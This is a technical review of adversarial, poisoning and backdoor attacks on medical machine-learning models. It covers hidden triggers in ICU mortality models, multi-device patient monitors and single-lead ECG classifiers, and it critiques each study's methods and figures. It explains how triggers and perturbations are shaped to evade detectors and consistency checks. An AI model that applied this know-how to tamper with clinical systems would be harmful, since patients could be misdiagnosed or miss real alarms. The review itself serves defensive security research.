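To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds the trigger to some training records and labels them with the desired outcome, such as "survives", so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that outcome.

Checking whether systolic and diastolic blood pressure move together as usual might expose a crude trigger, such as one that raises systolic pressure for many hours without changing diastolic pressure. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, published in 2021, describes a trigger designed to avoid such detection. The researchers calculated the covariance of real records, which describes how much measurements vary and how they vary together, and shaped the trigger to match it.

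One backdoor attack targeted mortality models trained on MIMIC-III, using 21,139 intensive-care stays. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 97% of the time on average against logistic regression, a simple neural network and an LSTM. The same poisoned data worked on all three, so the attacker did not need to know which model the hospital would choose. The models performed about as well as before on ordinary records, so routine testing would not reveal the backdoor.

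The success rate is the share of records containing the trigger that received the attacker's label, so it includes patients whom a clean model would have misclassified anyway. Five percent of the 21,139 records is about 1,060, and altering that many unnoticed would be hard inside one hospital. The attack is more plausible for someone who prepares a dataset that other developers download.

Poisoning could also weaken a detector. RADAR learns what is normal from records that its developers assume are unaltered. If some of those records contain the trigger, the autoencoder may learn to rebuild it as an ordinary pattern.

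### A trigger made of missing values

Members of the same group later found a trigger that required far less poisoned data. Their mortality models used a grid of 816 cells, which held 17 measurements over 48 hours. In health records of this kind, about 57% of the cells are empty. Developers fill the gaps but often also give the model a mask, a second grid that marks which values staff measured. Joe and colleagues used a particular mask as the trigger.

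A random mask would look unnatural, because some measurements are usually taken together and others only rarely. To produce realistic masks, the group trained a variational autoencoder, a network that can generate new examples resembling its training data.

Against a regression model, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with 0.4% of the training data poisoned, or about 85 records in a dataset of 21,139 stays. The 2021 trigger had needed 3%, or about 630 records. The mask is easier for a model to learn because it is always the same, whereas the earlier trigger varied from record to record.

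The attack had little effect on ordinary predictions, lowering the area under the precision-recall curve by about 0.01 on average. Only the version that taught models to miss deaths did noticeable harm, when it poisoned 5% of the data. Just 13.5% of the training records ended in death, so relabelling 5% of all records removed more than a third of the deaths from which the model could learn.

Joe and colleagues could also aim the attack at a chosen group, patients who weighed more than 80 kg. To stop the trigger from working on everyone else, they added it to some lighter patients' training records without changing the labels. This worked for most of the models.

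The group concluded that people inspecting the data would be very unlikely to notice the trigger. They based this on the mathematical similarity between generated and real masks, not on a test with inspectors. The generated mask may look normal for patients in general, but it replaces the mask of one particular patient. Applying it means deleting results that a laboratory sent and adding results for tests nobody ran. Comparing the record with the laboratory's own list of tests would expose both changes.

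RADAR's input would not include the mask, only the filled-in values, though deleting a real result can change those values too. Developers can prevent this attack by leaving the mask out of the model's input, but they would lose information that often makes predictions more accurate. Backdoors can also target models that process notes. In *BadCLM* (2024), the triggers were short letter strings such as "mn" and "cf".

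### Adversarial training on health records

Developers can also use adversarial training to make a model more resistant to attack, though this usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered data. The clearest medical measurement of this loss comes from images. In *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models* (2024), adversarial training reduced a model's AUROC on unaltered mammograms from 0.704 to 0.685. Several attacks lowered the original model's AUROC to between 0.205 and 0.531. After adversarial training, it stayed between 0.548 and 0.634 under attack, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

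*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises a common explanation for this loss. Some patterns in the data help a model predict correctly but change easily under small perturbations. Adversarial training discourages the model from using them, which makes it less sensitive to such changes but somewhat less accurate. In a health record, a faint rise in lactate might be such a pattern, because it is a real warning sign that a small change can erase.

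Recent studies only partly answer whether altered health records can be detected. In *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that replaces some of a patient's values with values drawn from the whole dataset. Each measurement keeps its usual range and frequency across patients, but the relationships between measurements break down. A program that checks one measurement at a time would have trouble detecting the changes.

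The group then added such records, correctly labelled, to the training data of a mortality model built on MIMIC-IV. The model's AUROC on ordinary patients rose slightly. However, the group had first cut the training set from 36,791 records to 9,198, and a model with little training data often benefits from extra examples of many kinds. The result shows that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy when data are scarce, but the group tested the retrained model only on unaltered records, so they did not test whether it had become harder to attack.

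Eniolade tested resistance more directly in 2026, also with a mortality model trained on MIMIC-IV. An attack based on FGSM lowered the AUROC of an undefended logistic regression model by 0.233. It had no effect on an adversarially trained XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees.

The apparently complete protection may only reflect a weak attack. Decision trees have no slopes, so the attack used those of a separate logistic regression model, and changes chosen this way may not work on the trees. Eniolade acknowledges that the test cannot show whether the model was resistant or the attack amounted to random noise.

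The comparison also lacks an XGBoost model without adversarial training, so the type of model could explain the difference. Each AUROC came from 100 randomly chosen patients. If one in ten died, each AUROC depended on only about ten deaths. Another test moved each patient's data step by step towards those of a patient with the opposite outcome. Predictions flipped after an average of 44 steps for the adversarially trained model and 42 for a random forest whose only defence was recalibration of its predicted probabilities.

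These studies do not establish whether, or by how much, adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary patients' health records. A useful experiment would compare models of the same type trained on the full dataset with and without adversarial training, measuring their accuracy both on ordinary patients and under a strong attack.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector that catches existing attacks may fail against one designed to avoid it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls this an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete, using everything known about how the defence works. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends testing a detector first against an attacker who does not know it exists, which any detector should withstand, and then against one who knows it completely. If only the second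 attacker succeeds, a third test can show whether knowing just the type of detector is enough to evade it.

Wang and colleagues tried to make their attack harder to detect with the squared-distance penalty described earlier, which was meant to make altered records follow the same distribution as real ones. But the penalty contains no information about other patients or about RADAR. In one version of the attack, the altered records as a group became slightly less similar to the real ones, by the researchers' own measure.

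An attacker with full knowledge would instead search for a record that flips the prediction while staying below the thresholds of all three RADAR checks. Researchers could test this attack with standard gradient-based methods, because the autoencoder and the mortality model are both differentiable. Until someone does, the 90% detection rate has been shown only for attackers who ignore the detector.

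Work on other data that change over time suggests that the difference could be large. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, note that standard attacks often leave visible jumps in a time series. They trained a network to recognise altered series, then used it to guide the attack:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · sign(∇[ L(f(xₜ), y) − α log D(xₜ) ])

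L is the error of the target model f, and D is the recognition network's estimate of the probability that the series has been altered. Each step changes the series to increase L and lower D, and α sets how much avoiding detection matters. Across six datasets and four types of model, this method gave a better balance between misleading the model and escaping detection. None of the six was a set of health records, but the method doesn't depend on what the numbers represent.

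Even researchers who test their own detectors this way can miss a weakness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined an image detector whose designers "seemed to have done everything right". The reviewers at first expected it to resist their attacks too, but found one that worked.

Some detectors are harder to evade. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) reports that attackers with some knowledge of two image detectors reduced detection rates from almost 100% to 85% at worst. An attacker with complete knowledge might reduce them further.

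*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) argues that it is often unrealistic to assume an attacker has full knowledge of the system. An attacker can learn about a model by querying it, but may not know which detector the hospital uses, because there are many possible detectors and no standard one. The review also advises against returning a "don't know" answer when the detector finds an attack, because that would let an attacker test altered records until one passed. Hospitals would find it hard to keep detections secret, since staff have to know about an alarm to investigate it. If many hospitals bought the same detector, an attacker could also study a copy.

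### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary records sounds accurate. How useful its alarms are depends on how common attacks are:

share of alarms that are real = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Here, s is the share of attacks the detector catches, f is the false-alarm rate, and p is the share of attacked records among all records. Nobody knows p for real hospitals, so the table uses invented values for a hospital that checks 100,000 records a year.

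| Records attacked | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.18% |

In the last case, staff would investigate about 14 alarms a day and find a real attack roughly once every six weeks. At ten minutes per alarm, the false ones would take more than 800 hours a year. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms for every real one are also likely to start dismissing alarms, including real ones.

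False alarms add up if the hospital checks each patient repeatedly. Suppose a model makes a new prediction every hour for 48 hours, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the alarms were independent, 91% of patients would have at least one. The real figure would be lower because one hour's record closely resembles the next. The same problem affects detectors for glucose sensors, which can produce a reading every few minutes.

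If one record in 10,000 is under attack, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real. Raising the thresholds enough to achieve this would let more attacks through. Such a low rate would also be hard to verify, because even the full set of 33,521 series that Wang and colleagues used would produce only about three false alarms.

A hospital could automatically clear most false alarms by comparing each flagged record with the laboratory's original results, or with stored hashes of the kind Finlayson and colleagues proposed. But a hospital with trusted originals could compare every record with them and would not need a detector to choose which ones to check. A detector would be most useful where no trusted original exists, for example when a bedside device sends a false reading from the start.

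## A patient-monitoring system fed by eight medical devices

When a bedside device sends a false reading from the start, the main evidence against it comes from the patient's other devices. A heart rate of 150 beats a minute is hard to judge alone, but suspicious if the motion sensor shows the patient lying still and the finger clip measures 70. In 2020, Newaz and colleagues attacked a model that combines readings from eight devices. Their most damaging attack lowered its accuracy by 32 percentage points and their weakest by 3. But no patient wore all eight devices, which limits what the study can show about agreement between them.

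### The devices and the eleven states

One device measures blood pressure and heart rate, another measures breathing and sweating, and a third tracks sleep and movement. The other five each measure one of glucose, blood oxygen, blood alcohol, haemoglobin and brain activity. Newaz and colleagues count ten vital signs, which they turned into 15 features, or model inputs. Blood pressure, for example, supplies two numbers.

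The model assigns each record to one of 11 states. Five are diseases or symptoms: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, excessive sweating, abnormal oxygen and abnormal blood sugar. The group calls the other six regular activities, although they include heart attack and stroke as well as sleeping, walking, exercise and stress. A person with high blood pressure can also be asleep, but the model can assign only one state. No device measures cholesterol, so the model must infer it from the other readings.

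The group used 70% of its 17,000 records for training and the other 30% (5,100) for testing. They tried four types of model: a neural network, logistic regression, a decision tree and a random forest. A decision tree sorts records with a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.

### What agreement between devices can do

Data from several devices helps a model tell conditions apart, because many look alike on a single device. Heart rate and sweating rise during both exercise and a heart attack, but only exercise usually comes with movement. Newaz and colleagues list the measurements they link to each state. For stroke, these are heart rate, blood pressure, haemoglobin, brain activity and movement. Some entries are strange, such as the one for sleeping, which leaves out the sleep monitor.

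Agreement can also expose a false reading, if something checks for it. Suppose a chest sensor and a finger sensor both measure heart rate, with a correlation of ρ. If an attacker shifts one reading by a standard deviations and the other by b, a common measure of how unusual the pair becomes is

d² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

When two readings have a correlation of 0.95, shifting one by one standard deviation gives a distance d of 3.2, which is very unusual even though that reading looks ordinary alone. Shifting both by the same amount in the same direction gives only 1.0. Shifting them in opposite directions gives 6.3, so an attacker who controls two devices but does not coordinate them is easier to catch than one who controls a single device. If the correlation were only 0.2, the single shift would give 1.02, and the second device would offer almost no protection.

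An ordinary classifier assigns every record to one of the 11 states without checking whether a real patient could produce it. An attacker therefore only needs readings that the model assigns to the wrong state, and controlling more devices gives the attacker more readings to change.

### Evasion results

The group simulated the attacks with standard software and did not tamper with any real devices. The table shows how much each attack lowered accuracy when the attacker would accept any wrong state, and how often it succeeded when the attacker wanted a particular one.

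| Attack | Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy drop (points) | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Decision tree | 90.16% | 32.27 | 15.68% |
| HopSkipJump | Neural network | 85.14% | 24.14 | 20.43% |
| Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) | Random forest | 90.21% | 12.29 | 8.22% |
| Fast gradient method | Logistic regression | 88.11% | 3.02 | 0.26% |

The decision tree's accuracy fell to about 58%, or roughly 1,650 more errors among the 5,100 test records. Targeted attacks are harder here because, of the 11 states, ten are wrong and only one of those ten counts as a success. Newaz and colleagues ran the targeted attacks on an unspecified portion of the data, so the denominator of the success rates is unknown. They report the best targeted result as 15.68% in their text but 20.43% in their table and introduction.

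Only the decision tree and the neural network were tested with the same attack, so the table can't show which of the four models is safest. Logistic regression was tested only with the fast gradient method, a close relative of FGSM, which works well on logistic models. It dropped by just 3 points, probably because the attack could make only tiny changes. The group does not report the limit on their size.

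HopSkipJump's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. With enough queries and no limit on how much it can change a record, this decision-based attack should mislead almost any classifier about almost any record. Most of the decision tree's predictions did not change, which suggests that either the changes were limited or the search stopped early.

The group classes HopSkipJump as a white-box attack, but it needs only the model's final predictions. The two largest accuracy drops in the table therefore required no knowledge of the model's internals, though the attacker did have to query the model repeatedly, which an outsider might find difficult in a hospital.

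### Poisoning results

In a separate experiment the group altered 10%, 20% or 30% of the training records.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Drop at 10% poisoned | Drop at 20% | Drop at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.37% | 1.65 | 2.03 | 2.15 |
| Decision tree | 90.16% | 4.31 | 15.88 | 27.31 |
| Neural network | 91.42% | 10.28 | 13.14 | 27.32 |
| Logistic regression | 88.11% | 9.28 | 18.93 | 28.21 |

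At 30%, every model except the random forest lost about 30% of its original accuracy, as if it had learned the false records as readily as the true ones. A decision tree can learn a false record by growing a branch to fit it. A random forest grows each tree from a different sample of the data, so when one tree fits a false record, the others tend to outvote it.

This does not explain the result for logistic regression, which has too few weights to memorise individual records. False labels scattered at random would not usually lower its score by 28 points. Newaz and colleagues write that they altered the "vital status" of the records, which could mean the readings, the labels or both, so the cause is unclear.

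Two of the starting accuracies also differ between the experiments. The random forest scored 95.37% before poisoning but 90.21% before the evasion attack, and the neural network scored 91.42% and 85.14%. For the random forest, this gap is more than twice the accuracy lost to 30% poisoning. The group does not explain the differences, but may have trained new versions of the models.

Altering 30% of the training data here would take changes to about 3,570 records. A developer who tested the finished model on trusted records would notice that its accuracy was near 60%. The backdoors described earlier are more worrying because they required far fewer altered records and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary inputs.

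### Which devices matter most

To find the most influential devices, Newaz and colleagues used an attack designed for decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to each record until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which gives the state. The attack looks for a nearby leaf with a different state and changes only the readings that separate the two leaves. If the last test is whether glucose exceeds 130 mg/dL, raising the glucose reading from 128 to 131 may be enough to change the state.

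The attack altered the glucose, heart rate and blood oxygen readings most. In one example, changing the glucose reading switched the model's diagnosis from high cholesterol to stroke. A doctor would not use glucose to tell those two conditions apart, so the result reflects the rules this decision tree happened to learn. The group ran the search on one tree, and another with similar accuracy might have different weaknesses.

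The group then removed the glucose, oxygen and heart rate devices from the system, one after another. The best targeted success rate was 14.59% with one device removed, 12.24% with two and 8.23% with three. They conclude that attacks work less well on systems with fewer devices. This fits the general rule that an attacker who can change every input benefits from having more inputs.

However, removing a device also takes information away from the model. A system without a glucose device can hardly recognise abnormal blood sugar. The group does not report the model's accuracy on unaltered data after each removal. To find out how many devices an attacker needs, they could have kept all eight in the model and let the attacker alter one, then two, then three.

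### When the changes are limited

The group also capped how much the attacks could change each reading. With a limit of 10%, HopSkipJump and the fast gradient method never succeeded in targeted attacks. ZOO had the highest targeted success rate at all three limits tested, while HopSkipJump caused the largest accuracy drops in untargeted attacks.

ZOO's untargeted attack lowered accuracy by 8.28 points at both 10% and 20%, so it probably was not using the extra room.

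A single percentage limit also suits these devices poorly. If it applies to the reading, a 10% limit allows a heart rate of 80 to become anything from 72 to 88, which would rarely matter. The same limit allows a blood oxygen level of 96% to fall to about 86%, which needs urgent attention, or rise to about 106%, which is impossible. Even a 3% change could move it below the 94% that the group treats as normal. Limits based on each device's usual error would better show which attacks could pass unnoticed.

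### Eight devices, but no shared patient

The readings came from separate public sources. Heart rate and blood pressure readings came from a database of synthetic fetal heart tracings and a government data file. Glucose readings came from a collection of diabetes records, haemoglobin readings from a health survey, and sleep data from a sleep-research database. Newaz and colleagues do not explain how they combined these into 17,000 records.

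One way to assemble a record would be to combine readings that fit the same label, such as a fast heart rate from one person and rapid breathing from another under "exercise". Both readings would fit the label, but they would not rise and fall together from minute to minute as they do in a real patient. A false reading would disturb that pattern, but a model trained on assembled records cannot learn the pattern.

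The attacks might therefore do less damage to a model trained on real patients, if it learned to use these relationships. Real data are also messier, with loose sensors and patients who have several conditions, so the model's accuracy before any attack would probably be lower than 90%. The study shows that standard attacks can mislead classifiers built on this kind of data, but its percentages are poor estimates of how a hospital system would perform.

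### HealthGuard: looking for readings that disagree

A year before the attack study, *HealthGuard* (Newaz, Sikder and colleagues, 2019) proposed a defence based on comparing devices. The program learns how vital signs change together during 12 ordinary events (seven activities and five diseases) and tries to recognise records that do not fit these patterns. For example, if the heart monitor's readings fit exercise while the other devices' readings fit sleep, someone may have altered a reading.

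HealthGuard uses a neural network, a decision tree, a random forest or a method that compares each record with the most similar ones in the training data. Its developers trained it on data for eight devices and tested it against three kinds of attack.

Good results against those three kinds would not show that HealthGuard can recognise others. Newaz and colleagues do not report running it on the altered records from the 2020 study, which was the obvious next test.

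### SHChecker: searching for changes that pass the check

Two members of the group later tested whether an attacker could get past such a check. In 2024, Haque, Rahman and Uluagac's *Formal Threat Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Control Systems* presented SHChecker, which attacks a disease classifier and a consistency check at the same time.

The check considers the eight measurements two at a time, which gives 28 pairs. For each pair and each state, such as high blood pressure, it plots all the training patients' readings and draws a boundary around each dense cluster. A record passes only if every pair of its readings falls inside a boundary for the state the classifier has chosen.

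SHChecker turns the classifier and these boundaries into a long list of logical and arithmetic conditions. It adds two conditions for the attacker:

number of readings altered ≤ M

|change| / |original reading| < A, for every reading

A solver then searches for an altered record S′ that meets all of them, is classified as the attacker's chosen state, and passes the check for consistency with that state. If no such record exists, the solver can prove it, which ordinary attacks cannot do.

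The main example is a patient whom the attacker wants to move from high cholesterol to high blood pressure.

| | Heart rate | Systolic pressure | Diastolic pressure | Blood oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 122.9 | 76.0 | 153.6 | 93.2 |
| Altered to mislead the classifier only | 122.9 | 73.5 | 153.6 | 98.5 |
| Altered to pass the check as well | 120.3 | 81.9 | 149.7 | 98.5 |

(The two pressures appear to be the wrong way round, since diastolic pressure cannot exceed systolic.)

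With the check in place, the attacker had to change four readings instead of two. That is useful if each reading comes from a separately protected device, but less useful here because one cuff usually supplies both blood pressures. The extra changes were small, under 3 beats a minute for heart rate and about 4 and 6 mmHg for the pressures. For some other patients, the solver found an attack that passed the check by changing only one reading.

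The number of readings an attacker must change depends on the goal. Making a normal patient appear to have high cholesterol required changing three: heart rate, glucose and alcohol. Making the system mistake high blood pressure for abnormal oxygen required changing four. Making it mistake high cholesterol for excessive sweating required changing only heart rate and breathing, without altering the sweat sensor's reading.

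These odd results probably come from the data, a set of 17,000 records called HealthGuard that Haque and colleagues describe as synthetic. Their decision tree splits patients at values such as 94.0, 100.5, 130.5 and 20.5, which nearly match the limits of the normal ranges they list for blood oxygen, heart rate, glucose and breathing rate. It looks as if someone used those limits to assign the patients' states, and the tree then learned the limits from the data. In that case, the accuracy figures measure how well a model recovers a set of rules, and a successful attack often amounts to pushing a reading across one of the limits.

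With the same check in place, SHChecker's solver found more attacks on logistic regression than on the decision tree or the neural network. Logistic regression had appeared very resistant in 2020, so this result supports the suspicion that the earlier attack was weak.

The consistency check raises many false alarms, which is a serious practical problem. It treated 3,033 of the 17,000 ordinary records, or 18%, as outliers, while the previous section's example of 14 false alarms a day assumed a rate of only 5%. A looser boundary would cause fewer false alarms but leave more room for an attacker.

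Haque and colleagues also used real recordings from 32 patients under anaesthesia at a hospital in Adelaide. They dropped measurements unrelated to the alarms, which left 26 measurements and 209,115 samples. To make a normal patient appear short of oxygen, they had to alter more than 20 of the 26 measurements. In another case, changing eight readings by 2% to 10% replaced one set of alarms with another that included false warnings of low blood pressure and too much anaesthetic gas. The paper expands some of the abbreviations differently, but six of the eight readings are probably gas concentrations from the anaesthesia machine. If so, an attacker might need access to only that machine and the blood-pressure monitor.

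Preparing the conditions took hours, after which the solver took just over five minutes for 30 measurements. That is fast enough only if the patient's readings are fairly stable. The method also assumes that the attacker knows both models and can see the patient's current readings.

For neural networks and logistic regression, SHChecker uses a simplified copy of the model, so a proof that no attack exists applies only to the copy. On the anaesthesia data, the neural network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 in the original and 0.89 in the copy. It is also unclear whether the attacks would get past a check that considers all the measurements together. One table lists 97% to 100% of them as successful against such a check, but the accompanying text describes them as detected.

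### Readings from the same patients

Newer studies use several signals recorded from the same person, so the relationships between the signals are real, but the attacks are still simulated. In *DSTAN-Med*, Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026) trained a detector on six signals at a time from two intensive-care databases and from 15 healthy volunteers wearing chest and wrist sensors. One part of the network compares the sensors with one another, and another follows each signal over time.

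The detector caught 73% of the mildest attacks on each of the two intensive-care datasets and 68% on the wearable sensors. In a test on the first dataset, removing the part that compares sensors lowered detection from 88.6% to 79.4%, so the comparison did help. But the detector had trained on the same four kinds of false reading it faced in the test, and each attack altered only one signal at a time. Hasan and colleagues list coordinated changes to several signals as future work.

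They also added a filter that cancels an alert if every reading is plausible and has not changed too fast. The filter accepts a heart rate from 20 to 300 and a blood oxygen level from 50% to 100%. In their tests, it reduced false alarms and hardly affected detection. An attacker who knew about the filter could make it cancel correct alerts by keeping each change slow and within those wide limits.

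In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to improve detectors by choosing which patients to train them on. They simulated attacks on every patient, selected the group that the attacks affected less, and trained the detector on those patients' ordinary and attacked data. They reasoned that a detector trained on erratic records would learn to accept too much as normal. Across three sets of patient records, this approach raised the share of attacks detected by an average of 16.2% for black-box attacks and 3.9% for white-box attacks, compared with training on all patients' ordinary data.

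Here too, the attacker altered one measurement per dataset and did not try to avoid the detector. In the test on mortality prediction, the false pacemaker rates ranged from 150 to 200 beats a minute, although the highest rate in the unaltered data was 130. A rule that rejected anything above 130 would have caught all of them without comparing devices.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, tested coordinated attacks directly on 627 intensive-care recordings that contain both a heart tracing and the pulse signal from an oximeter. The simulated attacker altered one signal, both separately, or both together so that they still matched.

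Six detectors did best when the attacker altered both signals separately, as the correlation example would suggest. Their AUROC for telling each altered segment from its own original was 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 when the attacker altered only the pulse signal. AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.55 when the attacker replaced both signals with a matching earlier stretch from the same or another patient; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Slowing down or speeding up both signals together was equally hard to detect. A seventh detector, built to compare the timing of heartbeats and pulses, did no better on these attacks.

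Replaying one signal was also hard to detect, even though it then no longer matched the other. The mismatch did not stand out because the replay lasted only two seconds and the timing between heartbeat and pulse varies widely in intensive-care patients.

Some monitors reduce false alarms by requiring signals to agree, which can help an attacker. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins built a simple monitor that sounds an alarm for a stopped, very slow or very fast heart only if two signals both show it. For a stopped heart, this rule cut the share of false alarms that got through from 52% to 4.5%, but it also cut the share of true alarms that sounded from 88% to 65%, even with no attack.

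An attacker who controlled only the pulse signal could rarely create a false alarm on this monitor, because the heart tracing would not agree. But replaying two seconds of the pulse signal prevented 38% of the alarms for patients in real danger, and replaying both signals prevented 48%. These percentages come from only 47 recording segments, and a commercial monitor may behave differently. Still, any rule that requires two devices to agree lets an attacker who controls either one block an alarm.

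Finally, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained a random forest to tell attacks from sensor faults and real emergencies. It recognised attacks well, with an F1 score of 0.97, but it identified only two of the 92 segments from real emergencies and labelled 71 of them as attacks. Adding more training examples of emergencies raised the F1 score for emergencies only to between 0.2 and 0.3. If staff relied on such a program, they might dismiss a real cardiac emergency as tampering.

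## Altered heart tracings from a single-lead ECG

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the small voltages the heart produces with each beat. Hospitals normally record 12 views of these voltages, called leads, while a watch or patch records one. Someone who checks their heart with a watch usually has only that one signal and no second device to check it against. In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) altered single-lead tracings in ways that specialists found hard to see, and caused a neural network to misread most of the tracings it had previously read correctly.

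### The recordings and the network

The experiment, described in the group's preprint *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), used 8,528 recordings from a 2017 public competition, each lasting between 9 seconds and about a minute. Of these, 5,076 showed a normal rhythm, 758 atrial fibrillation and 2,415 some other rhythm, while 279 were noise. In atrial fibrillation the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, which makes the pulse irregular and raises the risk of stroke.

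The network used a design that had won the competition. Its 13 convolutional layers slide small filters along the tracing to find local patterns. The group trained it on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 88%, and its F1 score across the three rhythm classes was 0.87.

### Why a standard attack leaves steps in the tracing

The gradient of the model's loss can have opposite signs at two readings taken a three-hundredth of a second apart, so PGD may push one reading to the upper limit of the permitted change and its neighbour to the lower limit. This produces a faint grain in a photograph, but in an ECG tracing it produces square steps that a beating heart does not.

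Smoothing the finished attack would remove the steps but also most of the attack. Suppose PGD changes five neighbouring readings by +10, −10, +10, −10 and +10. Averaging all five leaves a change of only +2 in the middle. Han and colleagues therefore built the smoothing into the search. They looked for a raw change u that misleads the network after smoothing:

x′ = x + (1/5) · (K₁ ∗ u + K₂ ∗ u + … + K₅ ∗ u)

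Each K is a bell-shaped set of weights, and ∗ replaces each value in u with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The five sets span 5 to 19 readings, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds. The attack starts from the result of 20 ordinary PGD steps, then takes 40 more on u. Because it calculates the slopes through the averaging, it favours changes that neighbouring readings can share.

No reading could change by more than 10 units, which *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives as 10 microvolts. The tall spike in a typical heartbeat is around a hundred times that size.

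### What the network and the clinicians saw

The attack was designed to make the network classify recordings of atrial fibrillation as normal rhythm. For all other recordings, any wrong classification counted as a success. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly, which would reduce accuracy from 88% to roughly 23%.

The preprint gives no separate figure for atrial fibrillation, where a false "normal" could do the most harm. Only about 9% of the recordings showed it, so the attack could have failed on all of them and still had a 74% success rate overall. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) incorrectly reported that 74% of normal tracings were mistaken for atrial fibrillation.

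Two specialists, one of them an expert in the heart's electrical system, compared 250 altered tracings with their originals. On average, they judged 246.5 pairs to belong to the same class, so the changes almost never altered the medical meaning.

In a second test, the specialists tried to tell original tracings from altered ones in 100 pairs. They identified 95% of the tracings altered by ordinary PGD but only 62% of the smoothed ones, where guessing would give 50%. The group calls the smoothed tracings indistinguishable from real ones, which is a slight overstatement because 62% over two readers and 100 pairs is unlikely to be chance. But a doctor in a clinic would probably do worse, with no original for comparison and no warning that something was wrong.

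### A band of misleading tracings

Adding a little noise to an altered tracing often fails to undo the attack, which suggests that these tracings are not rare, isolated points. Han and colleagues made 1,000 variants of one altered tracing by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misread all of them. Across the test set, noise of this kind still produced misleading tracings for 87.6% of the recordings that the attack had flipped.

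Plotted together, the 1,000 variants form a band around the original tracing. The group made hybrids by joining the left part of one variant to the right part of another at a point where the two crossed, and the network misclassified these too. It also misclassified another 1,000 tracings that the group made by picking a random voltage within the band at each moment and smoothing the result.

Blocking known altered tracings would therefore achieve little, because an attacker can easily make more. Adding slight random noise to every incoming tracing would probably not help much either, though the experiment is a fairly weak test of that. Smoothing shrinks the random noise from a standard deviation of 5 units to about 1.5, while the attack was allowed 10 units. Smoothing also pulls the random picks towards the middle of the band. So the results show a region of misleading tracings around each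 successful attack, but not that every smooth tracing inside the band would mislead the network.

Han and colleagues doubted that adversarial training would protect against attacks unlike those in the training data. They preferred mathematical proofs that no small change can alter a prediction, and networks that rely on coarser features, such as the time between beats. They also wanted devices to certify that nobody had changed a recording since it was captured. One such proposal, *ECGGuard* (2026), embeds a watermark in the ECG signal.

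### Attacking a live signal

The attack by Han and colleagues needs the complete recording to calculate the change. An attacker interfering with a live measurement would have to prepare the change in advance, without knowing exactly when recording will start or where in the heartbeat the change will fall.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, simulated this problem with the same public recordings and a 34-layer network. They searched for a change that worked on average over many random shifts in time:

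min over x′ of E[ D(t(x′), t(x)) − c · log P(target | t(x′)) ]

Here t is a random shift, D measures the distance between the original and altered tracings, P is the probability the network gives to the rhythm the attacker wants, and the constant c sets the balance between D and P. The search also removed from the change any frequencies that ECG devices normally filter out, since a device would delete them anyway.

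The group calculated each change from a single recording, then added it to 100 randomly chosen recordings of the same class, at 200 random offsets. The average success rate was between 97% and 100% for every combination of original and target rhythm. Making atrial fibrillation read as a normal rhythm worked 99.97% of the time. The attack therefore does not need precise timing, at least in software.

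These changes lasted 30 seconds. When the group shortened them in steps down to 5 seconds, the success rate fell considerably for most combinations. It fell least when the target was the broad "other rhythm" class. It also fell more slowly for atrial fibrillation, perhaps because one irregular stretch is enough for the network to give the whole recording that label.

The group also set a minimum size for the change, to make it work at most offsets and on other patients. This minimum makes the change harder to hide, and no clinician checked these tracings. In the same study, three cardiologists examined 36 other tracings, made by a simpler attack on stored recordings, and gave each one the same diagnosis as its original.

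Attacks succeeded much less often on real equipment than in simulation. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, attacked a network that classifies heartbeats one at a time. In simulation, a short disturbance made the network report a premature beat from the upper chambers 65.4% of the time, and one from the lower chambers 56.2% of the time. They then added the disturbances to a healthy volunteer's signal during measurement, 40 times in each two-minute trial. On average, this produced only about five extra false upper-chamber beats and three extra false lower-chamber beats per trial, or 12% and 8% of attempts. Even without an attack, the network wrongly reported about 12 premature beats per trial.

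Ono and colleagues suspect that noise in their hardware and small variations in the length of each heartbeat made the attack less successful. They conclude that an attacker would need physical access to the device and inside knowledge of the model, which suggests hospital staff, and that a specialist looking at the tracing would become suspicious. A better-designed attack might succeed more often, but so far attacks on a live signal have achieved near-perfect success only in simulation.

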